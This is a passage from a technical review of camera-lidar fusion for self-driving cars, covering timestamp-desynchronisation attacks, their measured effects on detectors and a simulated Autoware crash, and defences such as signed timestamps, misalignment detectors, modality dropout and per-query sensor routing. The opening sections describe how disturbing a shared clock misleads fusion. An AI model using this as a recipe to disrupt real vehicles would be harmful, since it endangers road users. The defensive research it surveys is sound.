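To try the attack on a physical network, Shahriar and colleagues connected four Raspberry Pi computers through automotive Ethernet, which links sensors in modern cars. Two replayed KITTI images and scans, one paired them, and the fourth, the attacker, disturbed the shared clock. Before the attack, the true time gap within each pair stayed below the 0.1-second tolerance. During the attack, the gap rose sharply, although the timestamps could still pass the check. The attack also briefly interrupted sensor messages, which might make it detectable.

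Finally, they attacked Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo by replaying old lidar scans with new timestamps. In one case, the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at an intersection. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also made the car's estimate of its own position drift, and the car ran into a kerb. These were individual demonstrations, and the team gave no success rate. Autoware's object detection relies mainly on lidar, and the simulated car used its camera for traffic lights, so the crashes don't show what a conflict between camera and lidar would do. The team did not test a real vehicle, where random network delays could make the attack harder to time.

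### Old data or conflicting data?

A late lidar scan doesn't match the current images, and it shows an earlier scene than the one the benchmark's labels describe. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the mismatch with the labels.

Old data lowers a detector's accuracy even when the sensors don't conflict. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, loses about half its score when half its scans are frozen. The evidence from BEVFusion is clearer. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by one frame, the images and scans matched, but average precision for cars fell to 9.6. It was 30.5 when only the lidar was late, so the current images improved the result even though they conflicted with the old scan.

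When the camera images are late but the lidar is up to date, the lidar still gives the objects' present positions, so the drop in accuracy is roughly the effect of the conflict between the sensors alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, images that were 0.5 seconds old lowered CMT from 70.3 to 61.2 mAP. A lidar-only version scores 61.7, so using the old images was slightly worse than using no cameras. A lidar delay of the same length lowered CMT to 24.8.

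Other studies also find lidar delays more harmful than camera delays, which would make sense if detectors take an object's position mainly from the lidar. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) reports that fusion is especially sensitive to lidar delays. *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues) reaches the same conclusion for four fusion algorithms in four kinds of traffic. It also finds early fusion the most robust approach, but MVX-Net, which Shahriar and colleagues class as early fusion, lost 88.5% of its score on cars with a delay of a single frame. The robustness of one early-fusion algorithm is therefore little evidence that others are robust.

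DejaVu's tracking results seem to reflect mostly the effect of conflicting data. When both sensors were five frames late by a constant amount, MOTA fell by only 1.4%, although the data were about half a second old. Such a small drop would be surprising if the test had compared the tracks with present-time labels. Random delays of up to five frames, which also scramble the order of the data, cut MOTA by 60.5%.

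A vehicle can partly correct for old data if it knows how old they are, by moving each detected box forward by the object's speed multiplied by the delay. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of misalignment that can leave out a delay shared by all sensors and allows for intended time gaps. If a detector combines one lidar scan with two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, the older definition gives a misalignment of 50 milliseconds even when every sensor keeps to its planned timing. The new measure counts only departures from that timing.

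### Compensating for a known delay

The simplest remedy is ego-motion compensation. The vehicle knows how far it has driven and turned since the scan, so it can move the old points to where they would appear from its present position. Wang and colleagues compared this with two other remedies on CMT. These are the mAP scores with the lidar 0.5 seconds late:

| Version of CMT | All objects, no delay | All objects, late lidar | Static objects, late lidar | Moving objects, late lidar |
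|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.3 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 9.0 |
| Ego-motion compensation | 70.3 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 11.9 |
| Training on late data | 68.4 | 63.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| AsyncBEV | 69.8 | 66.4 | 59.1 | 32.3 |

Without a delay, CMT scores 61.0 on static objects and 36.8 on moving ones. Ego-motion compensation therefore corrects most of the delay's effect on parked cars but little of its effect on moving traffic.

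AsyncBEV adds a network that compares the camera and lidar features on the bird's-eye-view grid and estimates a velocity for each grid square. It multiplies the velocity by the delay and shifts the late features by that distance, in addition to the ego-motion correction. If the delay is zero, so is the shift. The network has about 300,000 parameters, compared with 70 million in CMT's camera branch, and slows the detector only from 6.7 to 6.3 frames a second.

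Training on late data works nearly as well for CMT, but not for every detector. It lowered the score of UniBEV, a grid-based detector, from 62.0 to 53.6 on synchronised data. With the lidar 0.5 seconds late, UniBEV scored 45.9 after this training and 48.2 with ego-motion compensation alone.

Another option is to ignore the late sensor. CMT's camera-only version scores 38.3 mAP, more than the full detector scores with an uncorrected lidar delay of 0.25 seconds (35.9) or 0.5 seconds (24.8). But ego-motion compensation alone makes the old scan worth keeping.

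Fan and colleagues found that delayed camera images can also be worse than none. In their detector, images 0.1 seconds old lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 52.8 to 36.6 for cars and from 28.2 to 6.3 for pedestrians. With the camera switched off, the scores were 52.9 and 30.1.

The detector may have failed because it receives the time difference between each lidar point and the image, and the delay pushed these values outside the normal range used in its training. Misplaced pedestrians can hardly explain such a collapse, because the software had already corrected the points for the vehicle's own motion, and a pedestrian walks only about 15 centimetres in 0.1 seconds.

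Fan and colleagues added roughly one example with late data for every 80 normal ones to the training set, and F1 with late images recovered to 52.1 for cars and 26.8 for pedestrians. They suggest using data that is up to about 150 milliseconds late and dropping the sensor if the delay is longer.

*Timealign* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2024) predicts the current lidar features from three earlier scans, then uses the camera features to combine this prediction with the scan that arrived. It builds on GraphBEV, whose modules for calibration errors did not cope with delay. With the lidar one frame late, GraphBEV's average precision fell from 82.3 to 59.5 for cars and from 85.8 to 61.3 for pedestrians. Timealign reached 65.6 and 75.9 with the same delay, but it was slightly less accurate than GraphBEV on synchronised data. The test set was small, so the exact differences are uncertain.

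### When the timestamp is wrong

Ego-motion compensation and AsyncBEV both work only if the delay is known. If a clock fault or an attacker makes the timestamps wrong, both methods shift the data by the wrong amount or not at all.

Shahriar and colleagues recommend protecting the timestamps with cryptographic signatures, sequence numbers and several independent time sources. A signature alone wouldn't be enough, because a computer with a wrong clock can sign a wrong time. They also suggest that a vehicle slow down and leave more space when confidence in the timing is low.

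As a further check, they built a detector that compares the contents of the images and scans. It converts both into a common form, measures how similar they are across three consecutive messages, and flags patterns that differ from normal driving. Its area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it rates a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random normal one. They report an AUC of 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes for constant delays, and 0.92 and 0.88 for random delays. Random delays are harder to detect because some image–scan pairs still match by chance.

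*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called AION, which searches for the best match between the two sequences over time and scores how far that match departs from normal alignment. When both sensors are late by the same amount, as when BEVFusion's score for cars fell to 9.6, any check that only compares them with each other has little evidence of the delay. To detect a shared delay, a vehicle needs a reliable outside clock or an independent measurement of its own motion.

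## How can one network work with either sensor missing?

A vehicle that ignores a late or dead sensor needs a detector that works with the other one alone. It could carry separate camera-only and lidar-only networks as backups, but each adds another set of weights to store and load. Several teams have instead built a single network that accepts camera and lidar data together or either alone. Their designs differ a good deal, but their training method matters more.

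### Training with sensors removed

Modality dropout randomly removes one sensor's data during training but leaves the correct boxes unchanged, so the network has to learn to find them with the remaining sensor. The idea is older than today's fusion detectors. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues used it in *ModDrop* (2015) for a network that recognises gestures from several kinds of input, and came first among 17 teams in a 2014 competition.

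Some fusion detectors are trained on a random mix of examples with both sensors and examples with only one. Yan, Liu and colleagues trained CMT, the detector in *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), with both sensors half the time, cameras alone a quarter of the time and lidar alone a quarter of the time. Wang, Caesar and colleagues used the same shares in *UniBEV* (2023). Ge and colleagues split MetaBEV's training equally among the three cases, while *MambaFusion* lists a dropout rate of only 15%. Two other methods train on all three versions of every example. *SB-BEVFusion* (May 2026) describes presenting them in shuffled order. MEFormer, the detector in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding...* (2024), runs all three through the same decoder and is trained to minimise their combined errors.

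Dropout helped CMT and MetaBEV much more when the lidar was missing than when the cameras were. Without lidar, it raised CMT's score from 0.0 to 38.3 mAP and MetaBEV's from 2.9 to 39.0. Without cameras, CMT improved from 48.7 to 61.7 and MetaBEV only from 62.4 to 63.6.

Wang and colleagues varied the shares for UniBEV, always keeping both sensors in half the training. The mAP scores were:

| Training with lidar alone | Training with cameras alone | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
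|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 63.2 | 36.0 | 45.5 |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 64.0 | 35.8 | 57.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 63.8 | 33.2 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 0% | 60.8 | 3.0 | 55.9 |

Making 12.5% of training camera-only raises the score without lidar from 3.0 to 33.2, and quadrupling that share adds less than 3 points. Lidar-only training matters less, since a network trained without it still scores 45.5 on lidar alone. Wang and colleagues explain that a network with both sensors relies mostly on lidar, so its lidar features already get plenty of training, while its camera features need examples without lidar.

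Dropout reduces accuracy on clean data slightly or not at all. CMT's clean score rose from 69.1 to 70.3 mAP. MetaBEV's rose from 67.4 to 68.0, but its dropout phase started from an already trained network, so the extra training may explain the gain. SB-BEVFusion scores 0.5 points higher than its baseline in mAP and 0.6 lower in NDS. The clearest drop came when Ge and colleagues trained MetaBEV for a different task, drawing road maps. Its clean score, the average percentage overlap between predicted and real map areas, was 70.4 without dropout and 68.5 with it. Extending the dropout phase from 8 to 20 passes through the data reduced this loss to 1.2 points.

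### Why does an empty half cause trouble?

The layer after BEVFusion's concatenation takes an input of fixed length, so if the lidar fails, the software has to fill the lidar portion with something, usually zeros. The zeros remove the lidar's contribution from every sum the layer computes, so its outputs are unlike any that the later layers were trained on.

Suppose each sensor's features for a square are two numbers, one for evidence of a car and one for evidence of a pedestrian. The square contains a car, the camera features are $c = (0.8, 0.2)$ and the lidar features are $l = (1.0, 0.0)$. Concatenation gives $(0.8, 0.2, 1.0, 0.0)$. Because the network trained with both sensors, it relies mainly on lidar. It scores the car as $0.2\,c_1 + 0.8\,l_1$ and reports a box if the score is above 0.5. With both sensors the score is 0.96. Without lidar, $l_1$ is 0 and the score falls to 0.16, so the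 network misses the car despite strong evidence from the camera.

A shared feature space lets one network work with either sensor missing. The two sensors' features form lists of the same length, with the same meaning in each position, so the network can average the lists and read the car's score directly from the first position. If a sensor is missing, the network leaves its list out of the average, and the result is still the same length.

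| Fusion method | Car score, both sensors | Car score, no lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, zeros for the lidar | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Average, zeros for the lidar | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average of the working sensors | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average of the working sensors (camera 0.3, lidar 0.7) | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The network would still miss the car if it averaged in the zeros, so the software has to detect that the lidar is missing and leave it out of the average. Each position must also mean the same thing for both sensors. If the camera network put its evidence for a car in the second position, with $c = (0.2, 0.8)$, the average with both sensors would be 0.6 in the first position and the network would still report a car. Without lidar, the first position would hold only 0.2, and the network could miss the car. Ordinary training doesn't rule out this mismatch, because detection works while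 both sensors are present.

Modality dropout penalises the mismatch because the same later layers have to process camera features alone. It can also make concatenation work with either sensor missing. If the layer learned to score the car as $0.7\,c_1 + 0.7\,l_1$, the score would be 0.56 from the camera alone and 0.70 from the lidar alone, both above the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested three fusion methods in UniBEV, all with dropout, and the differences were small:

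| Fusion method | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 63.8 | 34.4 | 57.6 |
| Plain average | 64.1 | 35.1 | 57.6 |
| Learned channel weights | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |

Concatenation comes last, but by less than a point. It used 128 features per sensor instead of 256 to keep the fused list the same length, which may explain part of the gap. Averaging is a sensible choice, but the empty half that a missing sensor leaves in a concatenated list is a serious problem only for a network that has never trained with a sensor missing.

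A third approach is to estimate the missing sensor's features. Mohan describes a detector that is pretrained to reconstruct one sensor's features from the other's.

### One list for both sensors

CMT never puts camera and lidar features into fixed slots, so it has no empty half to fill. It works as follows:

1. Two networks turn the images and the point cloud into tokens, which are feature vectors that each describe one patch of an image or one square of the bird's-eye-view grid.
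2. For every image token, the software picks points at several depths along the line of sight and converts them to the lidar's coordinates. A small network turns these positions into a positional embedding and adds it to the token. Each lidar token gets an embedding of its square's position.
3. Object queries start from points spread through the scene. Each query's embedding combines its position as seen by the cameras with its position on the grid, so it can match both kinds of token.
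4. The queries attend to all the tokens at once. Six layers of this produce the boxes.

For a query $q$, attention computes a weighted sum over the tokens. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}}$$

where $k_j$ is the part of token $j$ that the query is compared with and $v_j$ is the information it passes on. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1 for any number of tokens. If the lidar fails, the list of tokens gets shorter and the formula still works.

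CMT's score of 0.0 without dropout shows that the network could run on image tokens alone but had not learned to locate objects with them. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, removing the grid part of the query's embedding lowered mAP from 64.1 to 55.4, while removing the camera part lowered it only to 62.6. Even with both sensors working, CMT seems to take positions mainly from the lidar grid.

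CMT trained with dropout also tolerates the loss of a single camera. Its NDS falls by 0.7 on average, and losing the front camera causes the largest drop, 1.1.

Replacing a sensor's data with zeros is a different test from removing its tokens. *ModalPatch* (2026), which introduces an add-on module for detectors whose sensors drop out at random, feeds zeros to its CMT, MEFormer and BEVFusion baselines and omits the missing input only for UniBEV. In CMT, zero-filled tokens would still take a share of the attention weight, so CMT could look less robust in this test than it is when the software removes the tokens.

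*CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lets queries attend to camera and lidar tokens together, but it can first discard tokens that probably show only background. During training, an image token counts as useful if its line of sight passes through a real object's box, and a lidar token counts as useful if a vertical line through its square does. Keeping only a quarter of the tokens lowered mAP on clean data from 70.0 to 68.1.

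### One grid for either sensor

The other designs build a bird's-eye-view grid that can come from either sensor. MetaBEV keeps the camera and lidar networks of the MIT BEVFusion but replaces the concatenation with learned queries, one for each square of a 180 by 180 grid. Each query computes a weighted sum of features from a few nearby places in the camera map, the lidar map or both. Separate small layers for the two sensors choose the places and their weights, so a missing sensor contributes no terms to the sum. After four rounds, two further layers let the queries exchange information. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, these two layers raised mAP from 61.7 to 64.2, a useful gain but far smaller than the 36 points that dropout added without lidar.

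UniBEV changes an earlier stage, the one that places image features on the grid. BEVFusion and MetaBEV need depth estimates for the images but not for the lidar, and Wang and colleagues argue that this difference leaves the two maps poorly aligned. UniBEV builds both maps in the same way:

1. A grid of 200 by 200 queries serves both sensors. Each query has several reference points at different heights above its square.
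2. For the camera map, the software projects these points into the images, and the query collects features around them. For the lidar map, it does the same in the lidar features. Neither map needs an explicit depth estimate.
3. The network fuses the two maps channel by channel. For channel $i$, with camera feature $C_i$ and lidar feature $L_i$,

$$F_i = w_i\,C_i + (1-w_i)\,L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i}+e^{b_i}}$$

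where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers learned in training. If one sensor is missing, the other gets a weight of 1.
4. A decoder turns the fused map into boxes.

Over all 256 channels, the learned weights add up to 106 for the cameras and 150 for the lidar, so the network relies more on lidar, but not overwhelmingly. Using one set of queries for both maps instead of two raised the average over the three sensor combinations only slightly, from 52.2 to 52.5 mAP.

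Wang and colleagues also retrained two competitors with dropout, under conditions close to UniBEV's. Without lidar, UniBEV scored 35.0, MetaBEV 25.9 and BEVFusion (apparently Liang and colleagues' version) 22.6. Wang and colleagues credit UniBEV's lead over BEVFusion to its better grid features and fusion method, but UniBEV may simply have a better camera stream. In the same study, UniBEV's camera stream scored 36.9 when trained alone, while a camera-only detector that uses the depth-estimation method of BEVFusion and MetaBEV scored 28.1. UniBEV and MetaBEV fell short of these camera-only scores by similar amounts, 1.9 and 2.2 points. The comparison is rough because the image networks may differ, but it suggests that better alignment explains little of UniBEV's lead over MetaBEV.

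SB-BEVFusion is the simplest of the three to add to an existing detector. It gives MIT BEVFusion's camera map as many channels as the lidar map. It averages the two maps when both sensors work and passes on the working sensor's map unchanged when one fails. The same convolutional layers and detection stage handle all three cases. Training takes only three passes through the tripled dataset because the networks that process the raw images and points stay frozen.

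This works well without cameras, raising the score from the baseline's 56.4 to 64.5. Without lidar, the score reaches only 20.0, up from 1.1. *SB-BEVFusion* suggests that UniBEV does better without lidar because of how it collects image features. The low score is probably also due to the frozen camera network, which learned to supplement a working lidar and was never trained to work alone. The network may also lack the lidar depths that guide the standard MIT version.

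The experiments also compare averaging with three alternatives: taking the larger of the two values, attention between the maps, and fading out one sensor during training. Averaging has the highest published retention ratio under the MultiCorrupt faults, 0.768, ahead of UniBEV's 0.766. However, its ratio calculated from the individual scores is only 0.763, which would put UniBEV first. Taking the larger value is the most accurate under these faults, with a mean NDS of 53.8 against 53.2 for averaging. Its retention ratio is lower only because its clean score is higher.

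### How close do they come to a single-sensor network?

Ideally, a network that handles every case should match a network of the same size trained only on the remaining sensor. The table gives validation mAP on nuScenes. Some of the single-sensor networks come from BEVFusion, which uses the same camera and lidar networks as MetaBEV and SB-BEVFusion.

| Detector | Image network | Clean | No lidar | Camera-only specialist | No cameras | Lidar-only specialist |
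|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | VoV-99 | 70.3 | 38.3 | 40.6 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| MetaBEV | Swin-T | 68.0 | 39.0 | 35.6 (BEVFusion) | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| UniBEV | ResNet-101 | 64.2 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| BEVFusion (Liu), with dropout | Swin-T | 68 | 32 | 35.6 | 63 | 64.7 |
| SB-BEVFusion | Swin-T | 67.4 | 20.0 | 35.6 (BEVFusion) | 64.5 | 64.7 (BEVFusion) |
| CrossRay3D | ResNet-50 | 70.0 | 34.0 | – | 66.5 | – |
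| MambaFusion | Swin-T, 8 frames | 74.9 | 50.4 | – | 63.8 | – |

Without cameras, the detectors that have a lidar specialist for comparison score within 2 points of it, and UniBEV slightly beats its own. Without lidar, CMT and UniBEV score about 2 points below their camera specialists. This narrowly misses the surviving-sensor standard of Yu and colleagues, but a vehicle would get nearly all of a specialist's accuracy without storing a second network. UniBEV also runs faster when a sensor fails, going from 1.6 frames a second with both sensors to 2.5 with cameras alone and 3.9 with lidar alone.

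The BEVFusion row comes from Yan and colleagues, who trained the MIT version with their own dropout scheme. Without lidar, their model scored about 32, while the standard model scores around 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues also list 32.0 for BEVFusion but cite the version by Liang and colleagues. Their figure probably comes from Yan's experiment, so it shouldn't count as evidence that a standard BEVFusion works without lidar.

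The camera specialist that MetaBEV appears to beat is BEVFusion's. Ge and colleagues report that a camera-only MetaBEV scores 49.4 with the same detection stage and 55.5 with another. Both scores are surprisingly high for a network that shares its camera stream with a detector scoring 35.6. If 49.4 is right, handling every case in one network lowers MetaBEV's score by more than 10 points.

MetaBEV's 39.0 is also hard to reconcile with the 25.9 that Wang and colleagues measured. They had to rebuild the detector from its description because its code was not yet public, and they trained without the usual data augmentation (altered copies of the training data). Differences of a few points between rows are therefore weak evidence of which design is best. The missing augmentation also explains much of UniBEV's low score of 58.2 without cameras, since its lidar specialist reached only 57.8 under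 the same training. *SB-BEVFusion* nevertheless presents its own 64.5 without cameras as a sign that it is more robust than UniBEV.

CrossRay3D's entries are for its smaller model, which uses images of 800 by 320 pixels, half CMT's resolution in each direction. Scores for its specialists are available only on the nuScenes test set, 44.9 for cameras and 66.7 for lidar. The full detector scores 1.8 points higher on the test set than on the validation set. If the specialists differ by a similar amount, CrossRay3D scores roughly 9 points below its camera specialist, a much larger gap than for CMT or UniBEV, and only slightly below its lidar specialist. When discussing the result without cameras, Yang and colleagues mistakenly give the NDS of 70.6 as the mAP, which is 66.5.

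*MambaFusion* reports its missing-sensor results only as percentages of clean mAP, 67.3% without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. The table's scores are calculated from these percentages and its clean mAP of 74.9. Its 50.4 without lidar is far above the other detectors' scores, but MambaFusion combines eight successive frames, which helps it estimate distance from camera images, and its standard procedure also merges predictions from mirrored copies of the input. A camera-only version with the same advantages would show how much of the 50.4 is due to dropout. Without cameras, MambaFusion loses 11 points, more than any other detector in the table, and scores about the same as much simpler lidar-only detectors.

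Without lidar, CMT, MetaBEV and UniBEV keep only 54 to 57% of their clean mAP. Their camera specialists do little better, so even a network that matched them would fall far short of its clean mAP. Further progress therefore depends mainly on better camera-only detection.

### Training on partial failures

Training a network with a whole sensor removed prepares it for the loss of that sensor, but not necessarily for damaged data. *CCF* (2026) compared two kinds of training on a detector that had to cope with rain, night and an unfamiliar city. Dropping whole sensors, as in CMT, brought only limited gains. Hiding complementary parts of the camera and lidar data worked better, and the pattern of the hidden parts hardly mattered.

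A more direct approach is to train on simulated failures. Yu and colleagues used their benchmark toolkit to damage part of the training data for MVX-Net. They randomly chose which examples to damage and which single fault to give each one. Damaging every example would have lowered clean accuracy significantly. On nuScenes-R, this training raised MVX-Net's overall ratio from 0.63 to 0.69. All of the gain came from camera faults, where average mAP rose from 44.3 to 49.1. The ratio for lidar faults fell from 0.43 to 0.41.

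Such training could not have taught MVX-Net to survive a lidar drop in any case, because its image features enter only through lidar points.

On Waymo-R, the ratio rises by only 0.01 to 0.02 when both figures average the same faults. The published rise, from 0.74 to 0.80, seems to compare averages over different faults. The 0.74 matches an average over all seven faults, while the 0.80 matches an average over six, with one lidar fault left out.

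Ge and colleagues also trained detectors on simulated faults, at random severities, with mixed results:

| Fault | BEVFusion (Liu), NDS before | After | MetaBEV, NDS before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° lidar view | 41.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 | 54.3 |
| 4 of 32 beams | 58.3 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 54.6 |
| All six images blank | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 69.3 |

With the narrow lidar view, MetaBEV gained 7.3 points and BEVFusion only 1.0, so the design mattered here. MetaBEV's queries can take more from the cameras where the lidar map is empty, while BEVFusion applies the same convolution everywhere. With four beams, both detectors did worse after the training meant to help them. The training may have included single-beam scans, and learning to handle those could reduce accuracy on milder cases.

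UniBEV has a similar limitation to BEVFusion. Its channel weights stay fixed after training and apply to every grid square, so a muddy camera gets the same weight as a clean one unless the software excludes that camera.

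## Can a detector judge which sensor to trust?

Partial failure can be harder to handle than total loss. If the lidar's cable breaks, the software receives no points and can signal the loss to the network. If mud covers the rear of the lidar, the scan still arrives on time, with good points ahead of the vehicle and almost none behind it. No single weight for the lidar suits this scan, because the detector should rely on the lidar for the area ahead and ignore it for the area behind.

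Park and colleagues tested CMT while narrowing the lidar's field of view in steps. With 60° left, CMT scored 35.0 mAP, less than the 38.3 it scores with no lidar, so deleting the remaining good points would have raised its score. CMT had trained with whole sensors missing but never with a mostly empty scan, and it probably treated the empty areas as evidence that nothing was there.

### How MoME routes each object query

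MoME, the detector that Park and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, builds on CMT. It has three decoders. One attends only to camera tokens, one only to lidar tokens, and one to both. The decoders appear to share one set of weights, so they differ mainly in the tokens they receive. A router chooses a decoder for each query:

1. Each query has a reference point in 3D space. The software projects this point onto the lidar's bird's-eye-view grid and into a camera image.
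2. A mask hides every token that isn't near one of the two projected points. It leaves 5 by 5 squares of the lidar grid, about 3 by 3 metres, and 15 by 15 cells of the image features.
3. An attention layer summarises these tokens, and a further layer turns the summary into three probabilities, one for each decoder.
4. The query goes to the decoder with the highest probability.

If mud covers the rear of the lidar, a query 20 metres behind the vehicle has an empty lidar window and a normal image window, so it should go to the camera decoder. A query 20 metres ahead should go to the combined decoder.

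Park and colleagues first trained the sensor networks and decoders for 20 passes through the data, with both sensors present. Every query went through all three decoders, and training minimised the sum of their errors. The team then froze everything except the router and trained it for two more passes, removing the lidar from a third of the examples and the cameras from another third. They trained the router to send every query to the camera decoder if the lidar was missing, to the lidar decoder if the cameras were missing, and to the combined decoder otherwise.

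These labels record which sensor the software removed, which doesn't always indicate which decoder would produce the best box. The router also never trains on partial failures, so it can handle them only if a blind patch looks like a small piece of a missing sensor. *SpikeOcc* (2026) describes a network that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The network uses the same kind of label, which is still "use both" when only some of the cameras fail.

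### MoME compared with CMT

Park and colleagues tested both detectors on the same simulated faults. The mAP scores were:

| Test | CMT | MoME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.3 | 71.2 | 0.9 |
| 180° lidar view | 49.0 | 54.2 | 5.2 |
| 120° lidar view | 43.9 | 50.6 | 6.7 |
| 60° lidar view | 35.0 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| No lidar | 38.3 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 of 32 beams | 54.9 | 55.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 of 32 beams | 25.9 | 30.5 | 4.6 |
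| Object failure | 66.7 | 67.0 | 0.3 |
| All images black | 61.7 | 63.6 | 1.9 |
| Mud on lenses | 65.0 | 65.6 | 0.6 |

MoME helps most when the lidar does not cover some directions. When either sensor is missing, it also scores slightly above the single-sensor versions of CMT (40.6 for cameras and 62.4 for lidar), so it meets Yu and colleagues' surviving-sensor standard.

The gain without lidar may come from the training rather than the router. MoME's first stage trains camera-only decoding on every example, while CMT received camera-only input a quarter of the time. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained the baselines themselves for *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, and MoME again beat CMT, by 2.8 points without lidar and 6.9 with a 120° view. But MEFormer, which merges the predictions from the different sensor combinations instead of routing queries, scored slightly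 higher than MoME on every test, so routing is not the only way to get these gains.

The object-failure scores remain doubtful. When Park and colleagues removed the lidar points from 90% of the objects, MoME still scored 63.0, about 20 more than it scores with no lidar. When Zhang and colleagues removed them from 50% of the objects, the lidar-only CenterPoint's score fell from 56.3 to 23.4, so their code evidently did remove the points. The MIT version of BEVFusion scored 34.3 in that test, not the 63.2 that Park and colleagues had measured. But MoME still scored 65.8. If it detected half the objects as well as on clean data and the other half as well as with cameras alone, its score should be nearer 55.

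### Why the router has to look locally

The simplest alternative to a router is to run all three decoders and keep the most confident result. Park and colleagues tried this, and the clean score fell to 33.4 mAP. They attribute the drop to the decoders' confidence scores being on different scales, so a score of 0.6 from one may be less reliable than 0.4 from another. This version's retention ratio was 113%, but only because its clean score was so low.

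A router that attended to the whole scene brought the score on clean data back to 71.0. But when the lidar's view was limited to 120°, it scored only 25.7, far below CMT, which has no router. In the same test, two other ways of gathering the evidence scored 32.1 and 44.2, and the local mask scored 50.6. All four versions scored within a point of one another when a whole sensor was missing, so the local mask helps mainly when damage affects only part of the scene.

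The router adds little time because each query passes through only one decoder. MoME takes 274 milliseconds per frame, compared with 270 for CMT and 310 for the version that runs all three decoders.

### Does the router choose correctly?

Park and colleagues counted how many queries went to each decoder:

| Input | Combined decoder | Lidar decoder | Camera decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 0% | 6% |
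| No lidar | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 120° lidar view | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on lenses | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Strong sunlight | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Fog, rain or night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

Judged by the labels used in training, the router picks the right decoder for 94% of queries on clean data, 92% without lidar and 100% without cameras. When lidar is limited to a 120° view, two thirds of the circle has no lidar coverage. The router then sends 62% of queries to the camera decoder, which is about right if the queries are spread evenly.

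Bad weather barely changes the routing. MoME beats CMT by 1.6 points in simulated fog and 0.9 in snow, but it also leads by 0.9 on clean data. In fog, it uses the single-sensor decoders less than in clear weather. Park and colleagues suggest that the few queries sent to the camera decoder may be critical in such conditions, but the share of queries sent to each decoder is little evidence for this. Using both sensors may still be the right choice at night, when the images often add useful information.

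A direct test would run every query through all three decoders and check how often the router picks the one that produces the best box. MoME already has the decoders for this, but Park and colleagues don't report such a test.

Zhang and colleagues came closer with Grace-BEV, an addition to BEVFusion and similar detectors. It places the image features on the grid in two ways, one guided by lidar depths ($A$) and one independent of lidar ($B$). A router computes the average and maximum of each lidar feature over the whole grid, and from these it predicts a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the mixture:

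$$F = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$$

Once the detector was trained, the team replaced only the rule for $\alpha$ and measured mAP again:

| Rule for $\alpha$ | No lidar | 120° lidar view | Average of five faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (lidar-guided) | 0.0 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| Always 0 (independent of lidar) | 31.6 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Always 0.5 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Fixed formula based on point density | 29.4 | 37.0 | 45.1 |
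| Learned router | 32.8 | 41.1 | 48.9 |

The learned router performs best, but a formula based on point density achieves most of the gain. The comparison also favours the learned router, because the rest of the network was trained with its weights.

The router's average weight without lidar is hard to reconcile with the table. Zhang and colleagues report that it falls only to about 0.49, from 0.81 on clean data. An empty scan should give the router the same input in every frame, so the weight should stay near 0.49 and the score should be close to the 24.1 for a fixed weight of 0.5, but the reported score is 32.8. Zhang and colleagues caution that $\alpha$ is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability.

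### Judging the whole scene

*SARFusion*, from September 2026, also describes three decoders and a local router, but adds a summary of the whole scene to the router's input. A small network computes this summary from all the camera and lidar tokens. During training, the network learns to match the summary to a text description of conditions such as the weather and time of day, but it needs no text when the detector is used on the road.

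Local routing alone gives 70.8 mAP, and adding the scene summary raises this to 71.1. Training the summary without the text descriptions gives 69.6, which is worse than using no summary. These comparisons all use clean data, so they don't show whether the summary helps when a sensor is damaged. The paper describes most queries moving to the camera decoder when the lidar fails, but it gives no detection scores for missing sensors.

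*SARFusion* reports large gains in simulated weather. Its score in fog is 69.2, which is 7.8 points higher than that of CMT (61.4), the best competitor in its comparison. That comparison leaves out MoME. Park and colleagues measured 66.3 for CMT in fog and 67.9 for MoME, which would reduce the lead to 1.3 points. *SARFusion* gives 66.3 as CMT's score in strong sunlight, so some of the figures may be in the wrong columns.

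*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes ReliFusion, a detector that weights the sensors instead of choosing between them. The network is trained to produce similar camera and lidar features for an undamaged scene and dissimilar features for damaged pairs. It uses these features to compute a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each sensor, then multiplies the information from each sensor by its score before adding the two.

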